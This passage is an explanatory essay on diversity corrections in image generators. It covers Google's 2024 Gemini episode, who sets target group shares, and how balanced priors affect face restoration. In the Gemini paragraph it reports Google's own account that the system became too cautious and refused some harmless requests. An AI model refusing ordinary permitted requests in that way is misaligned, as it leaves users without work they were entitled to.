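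The best-known failure of a diversity correction came from Google. In February 2024, its Gemini chatbot drew Black and Asian people when users asked for German soldiers of 1943, and it showed America's founding fathers with a similar range of ethnicities. On February 22, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. In a blog post the next day, senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said the system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. He didn't say how the tuning worked. Many observers suspected hidden prompt rewriting, but the same mistakes could have come from training.

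Google brought the feature back in late August 2024 with a newer image model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users. It still blocked photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and all pictures of children. Balestri's later audit of Gemini Flash 2.5 Image found no Black people in 1,600 pictures made from prompts such as "a person". If that system still had a correction for diversity, it had very little effect on these prompts. We can't tell whether the 2024 episode made Google more reluctant to correct the skew, because the model had changed too.

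The mistake in 2024 was to treat all requests for people alike. "A doctor" leaves the person's race open, while "a German soldier in 1943" largely settles it. A language model could tell many such prompts apart before rewriting them, but others are harder. An accurate picture of "a US senator in 1960" would nearly always show a white man, but someone making a poster for a school play might want a senator of any race or sex.

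### Who sets the shares

All these methods need a target mix of faces, which can't be derived mathematically. Matching the world population would mean about 17 Black people in 100 pictures of "a person", by Wei and colleagues' estimate. With equal shares, the number depends on how many groups the developer lists. It would be 25 with Shen and colleagues' four groups but 14 with FairFace's seven.

Merging groups can also hide the absence of one of them. Shen and colleagues put White, Middle Eastern and Latino faces in one category because their classifiers struggled to tell some of FairFace's categories apart. A model could fill that category's quarter of the images entirely with White people and still score perfectly. They acknowledge that fixed categories serve people of mixed background poorly, and that classifiers may leave out people with less typical features.

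Methods that need no labels still depend on some idea of what the groups are. In Choi and colleagues' method, that idea comes from whoever assembles the reference collection. In Debias Anything, it comes from the encoder, which learned what "a black person" looks like from pictures and captions that may contain stereotypes. Self-debiasing finds clusters without naming groups, but these may not be the groups that matter to the people in the pictures.

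d'Audiffret and colleagues point out that a control that can set a group's share to one half can also set it to zero. Users may never notice such a setting, since each of them sees only a few pictures. Publishing the target shares would at least let outsiders compare them with the output.

### Balanced output and a particular person's face

A model that produces equal shares of each group when it invents faces can still get a real person's face wrong when it restores a portrait. Nobody proposes applying a quota to restored portraits, but an example shows how meeting one could make individual results wrong. If a photo service had correctly restored portraits of 90 white and 10 Black customers, a half-and-half quota would push 40 of the white customers' faces towards looking Black.

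A balanced generator still makes errors. Even with posterior sampling, Jalal and colleagues' balanced generator returned the wrong animal for about a quarter of the 8-by-8 pictures, because a balanced prior can't restore lost detail. Changing how often a generator draws each group also doesn't enable it to produce faces it couldn't produce before.

Other remedies work on individual photographs. For sharp photographs, developers can adjust the generator to each one, which is slow, or users can describe the person's features in the prompt, which weakens the edits. For blurred photographs, posterior sampling and fair-pSp reduce the bias towards the majority group.

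The two goals can require different priors. Suppose a company wants its generator to match the world population, with about 17% Black faces. If it also uses that generator as the prior for exact posterior sampling of blurred portraits, a Black person's face will be about five times as likely to come back as another race as anyone else's is to come back Black (83/17 = 4.9). Making the two chances equal requires a prior with 50% Black faces, but then half the faces generated freely from that prior would be Black. A company that offers both services would therefore need a separate prior for each.
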